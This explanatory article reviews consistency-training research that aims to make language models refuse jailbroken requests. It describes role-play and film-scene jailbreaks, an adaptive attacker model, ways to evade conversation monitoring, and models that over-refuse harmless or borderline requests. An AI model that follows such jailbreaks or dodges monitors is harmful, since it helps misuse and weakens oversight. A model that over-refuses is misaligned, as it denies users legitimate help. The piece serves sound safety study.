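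The two methods also produced different styles of refusal. One jailbreak prompt instructed Gemini to play a boastful expert who never declines a question, and asked how to extract an ingredient of MDMA. After output training, the model dropped the role and refused. After activation training, it stayed in character and lectured the user about the law and the dangers without giving the method. The second reply is closer to Anthropic's ideal of an actor whose values stay the same in every role.

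### Learning from the student's own mistakes

In output training, the model studies replies that it gave before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages a model to memorise surface forms. In their version, from May 2026, two copies of the model begin the same. One copy, the student, replies to the disguised request. The other, the teacher, never changes. It reads the plain request and scores every token of the student's reply by

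log *P*(token | disguised request, student) − log *P*(token | plain request, teacher).

If the student begins with "Sure" at a probability of 0.8 and the teacher would give that word 0.01, the score is about 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student begins with "Sorry", to which it gives a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.99, the score is about −1.6, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. The student then writes new replies, so training targets its current mistakes.

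The method did well against an attacker that learned from its failures. For each defended model, Han and colleagues trained a small language model to write jailbreaks, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests that the defended model had not seen in training. The attacker got harmful help with 94% to 100% of the requests from the three models before defensive training, and with about 1% or fewer after on-policy training. The paper gives conflicting figures, from 4% to 17%, for the two Qwen models after ordinary output training. The third model, GPT-OSS-20B, resisted the attacker about equally well under both methods.

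To test whether training weakened the models' other abilities, the researchers gave the same models difficult science questions, maths problems and prompts with detailed instructions to follow. Each table cell shows the scores with no training, after output training and after on-policy training.

| Model | Science | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41% / 39% / 43% | 89% / 88% / 89% | 84% / 45% / 68% |
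| Qwen3 8B | 57% / 17% / 38% | 81% / 57% / 59% | 84% / 77% / 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% / 4% / 58% | 91% / 7% / 88% | 74% / 10% / 62% |

On-policy training usually did less damage, but still more than the word "minimal" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3 8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on maths, and all three models became worse at following instructions.

A safety score can be misleading on its own. After output training, GPT-OSS-20B never gave the attacker harmful help, but it also scored 4% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would get about 25%. It was probably refusing many of the questions or failing to give a usable answer, and Han and colleagues report that it refused far too much.

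Some of that damage may come from the training settings. In the jailbreak experiments, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was ten times as high for output training as for on-policy training. Output training also had one reply per request to learn from, while on-policy training had three to eight. A fairer comparison would tune both methods to the same level of safety and then compare the damage each caused.

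The study also does not show whether on-policy training reduces the unnecessary refusals that Irpan and colleagues found, because Han and colleagues did not test their jailbreak-trained models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They ran such a test only on models trained to mention safety hazards. Two of these models refused no more harmless prompts than before training, and Llama 3.1 8B refused somewhat more.

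That other kind of training addresses the second condition for consistency, responding to relevant facts. Before replying, the teacher reads a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. The student learns to respond as if it had read the fact too. When asked for a toddler's snack made with whole cherry tomatoes, the trained model warned of the choking risk. Han and colleagues trained on subjects such as medicines and chemicals and tested on others, such as children and animals. On-policy training beat output training in two of the three models and matched it in the third.

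### Who decides which details are irrelevant

Whoever creates a training pair judges that two requests should get the same reply. In one pair, Han and colleagues match a plain request for a phishing scam script with a disguised version, which asks for a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim into revealing bank details. They count the trained model's refusal to write the scene as a success.

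That is questionable because screenwriters have good reasons to write such scenes, and a scene can show a victim being deceived without being much use to a criminal. A reply that satisfied one request might well not satisfy the other, so the pair would fail the test for a fair rewording. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to always ignore whether a request is for fiction. The model would then look more consistent on the researchers' measure but respond less to a fact that sometimes matters.

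Irpan and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry, that models may learn to ignore too much. The decline in instruction-following is compatible with it. The instruction-following prompts add requirements to a basic task, such as a word limit, and a model trained to disregard additions might disregard these too. But general damage from the training could also cause the decline. A better test would add facts that should change the answer, such as a nut allergy in a recipe request, and count how often the model takes them into account.

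### Making a model consistently wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. Irpan and colleagues therefore warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe. If a model explains how to forge a prescription when asked directly, the training will teach it to do so when the request is disguised too. They avoided this problem by training only on requests whose plain versions the model refused.

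Training for consistency can also spread wrongful refusals. A model that wrongly refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program could learn to refuse when the user writes "stop" as well. Its refusal rate would then be the same for both wordings, but it would be less useful than before.

Keeping only the examples where a model refuses can teach it to refuse borderline requests too often. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 70% of the time. If researchers sample one reply and keep the example only when it is a refusal, every borderline request in the training set will push the model towards always refusing. This probably mattered little for Irpan and colleagues, who drew their requests from a collection of harmful ones, but it would matter in a training set built from everyday conversations.

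On-policy training without such a filter would instead push the refusal probability for the disguised request towards the teacher's 70%. The wording would no longer affect the odds, but the outcome would still depend on chance. If a developer wants every user to get the same answer, someone has to decide what that answer should be.

### A deeper value or a wider habit

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests disguised in many ways might now respond to the harm in each request, or it might have learned a longer list of situations in which to refuse. Neither training objective distinguishes these possibilities, because both reward the model for matching its response to the plain version of the request, regardless of why it refuses.

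Irpan and colleagues examined Gemma 3 4B's activations during their sycophancy experiments. As output training made the replies to the plain and altered questions more alike, the activations for the two questions moved further apart. So the model had learned to give the same reply while still processing the questions differently. This looks more like a habit than a general indifference to the user's opinion, although detecting an attempt to sway the answer and discounting it would also be a sensible way to reach the same reply.

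Activation training, by design, makes the model's internal processing of different versions of a prompt more similar, but it was the weaker defence against jailbreaks. Similar processing also doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the activations are only as good as the original model's understanding of the plain request.

Han and colleagues' attacker wrote new prompts for new harmful requests, so the models that resisted it had not just memorised their training examples. But the attacker started from the same kind of examples the models had trained on, mostly role-play and invented scenarios. Resistance to other kinds of disguise, such as codes or rare languages, would be stronger evidence that the models' refusals depended on whether a request was harmful.

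Anthropic hopes to achieve this kind of generalisation by a different route. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour to use good judgement in new situations. Researchers could test this against consistency training by training one copy of a model on explanations and another on matched pairs, then comparing how they handle unfamiliar disguises, harmless requests in the same disguises, and choices where refusal isn't an option. A model that has only learned to refuse more widely should fail at least one of these tests more often than a model that has learned the value behind the refusals.

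The difference matters when the model starts doing new kinds of work, for which nobody has prepared matched pairs. It may not matter to a developer whose users stay within the situations covered in training.

### What one refusal can support

One observed refusal is very weak support for a developer's claim in a safety report that its model refuses some kind of request. If a tester tries once and the model refuses, that result rules out only refusal rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with a 5% refusal rate would still refuse one time in 20. Stronger claims need different kinds of evidence, and collecting more replies won't supply all of them.

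| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can refuse this request | One refusal |
| It nearly always refuses these words in this context | Many replies to the same context |
| It refuses the request however users word it | Many fair rewordings, with several replies to each |
| Its refusals depend on harm | The same rewordings applied to harmless requests, which it should answer |
| The service withstands a determined attacker | Many attempts that adapt to earlier replies, with every safeguard running |

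Han and colleagues got very different results from two tests of the same model. After output training, Qwen3 4B gave no harmful help when the researchers tried one prepared jailbreak for each request. Against an attacker with 40 attempts, it failed on either 12% or 17% of requests; the paper gives both figures, and it is unclear which is right. Reporting only the first result would have made the model look essentially unbreakable.

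Test reports should state the number of requests, wordings per request and replies per wording, the temperature, and the judge's error rate. They should give both the average refusal rate and the share of requests the model complied with at least once. They should also list results for each wording separately, so readers can tell occasional slips from a wording that regularly gets compliance. The same table should show refusal rates for harmful requests and for harmless requests that resemble them. Developers should also say whether filters were running during the tests.

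Repeated trials matter just as much when testing whether a model follows its developer's own document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Like an average refusal rate, an average score for following a rule doesn't show where the failures are. The same score could come from occasional failures in every situation, which call for more reliable behaviour overall, or from constant failures in a few situations, which call for fixing those cases.

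### Safeguards that can see earlier conversations

Even a well-trained model will sometimes fail. A failure rate of 2.9% on ClearHarm's 1,068 disguised prompts still means about 31 harmful replies. Cloudflare's conclusion that refusals cannot be a complete safety boundary therefore also holds for models that are much better at refusing than the one it tested.

A model that starts each conversation afresh can't take a user's earlier attempts into account, but the company running the service can keep a record of them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, stopping the user after ten attempts instead of 100 cuts the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%.

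A record can also reveal a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests across several conversations, since the project can be recognised only when the requests are seen together. Each request might deserve an answer on its own, so a model that answered them all could be perfectly consistent and still contribute to the harm.

The record doesn't have to go into the model's context, where it might make the model more sycophantic, as memory features can. A separate monitor can count attempts or pass suspicious patterns to a person without changing how the model answers ordinary questions.

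Such monitoring has drawbacks. People often repeat a refused request for innocent reasons, such as a clumsy first wording, so a limit that is too strict will penalise users who have already been wrongly refused. Keeping records of conversations also reduces privacy. And a determined person can evade monitoring by opening several accounts, or by downloading a model and running it on a private computer, where no company tracks the requests.
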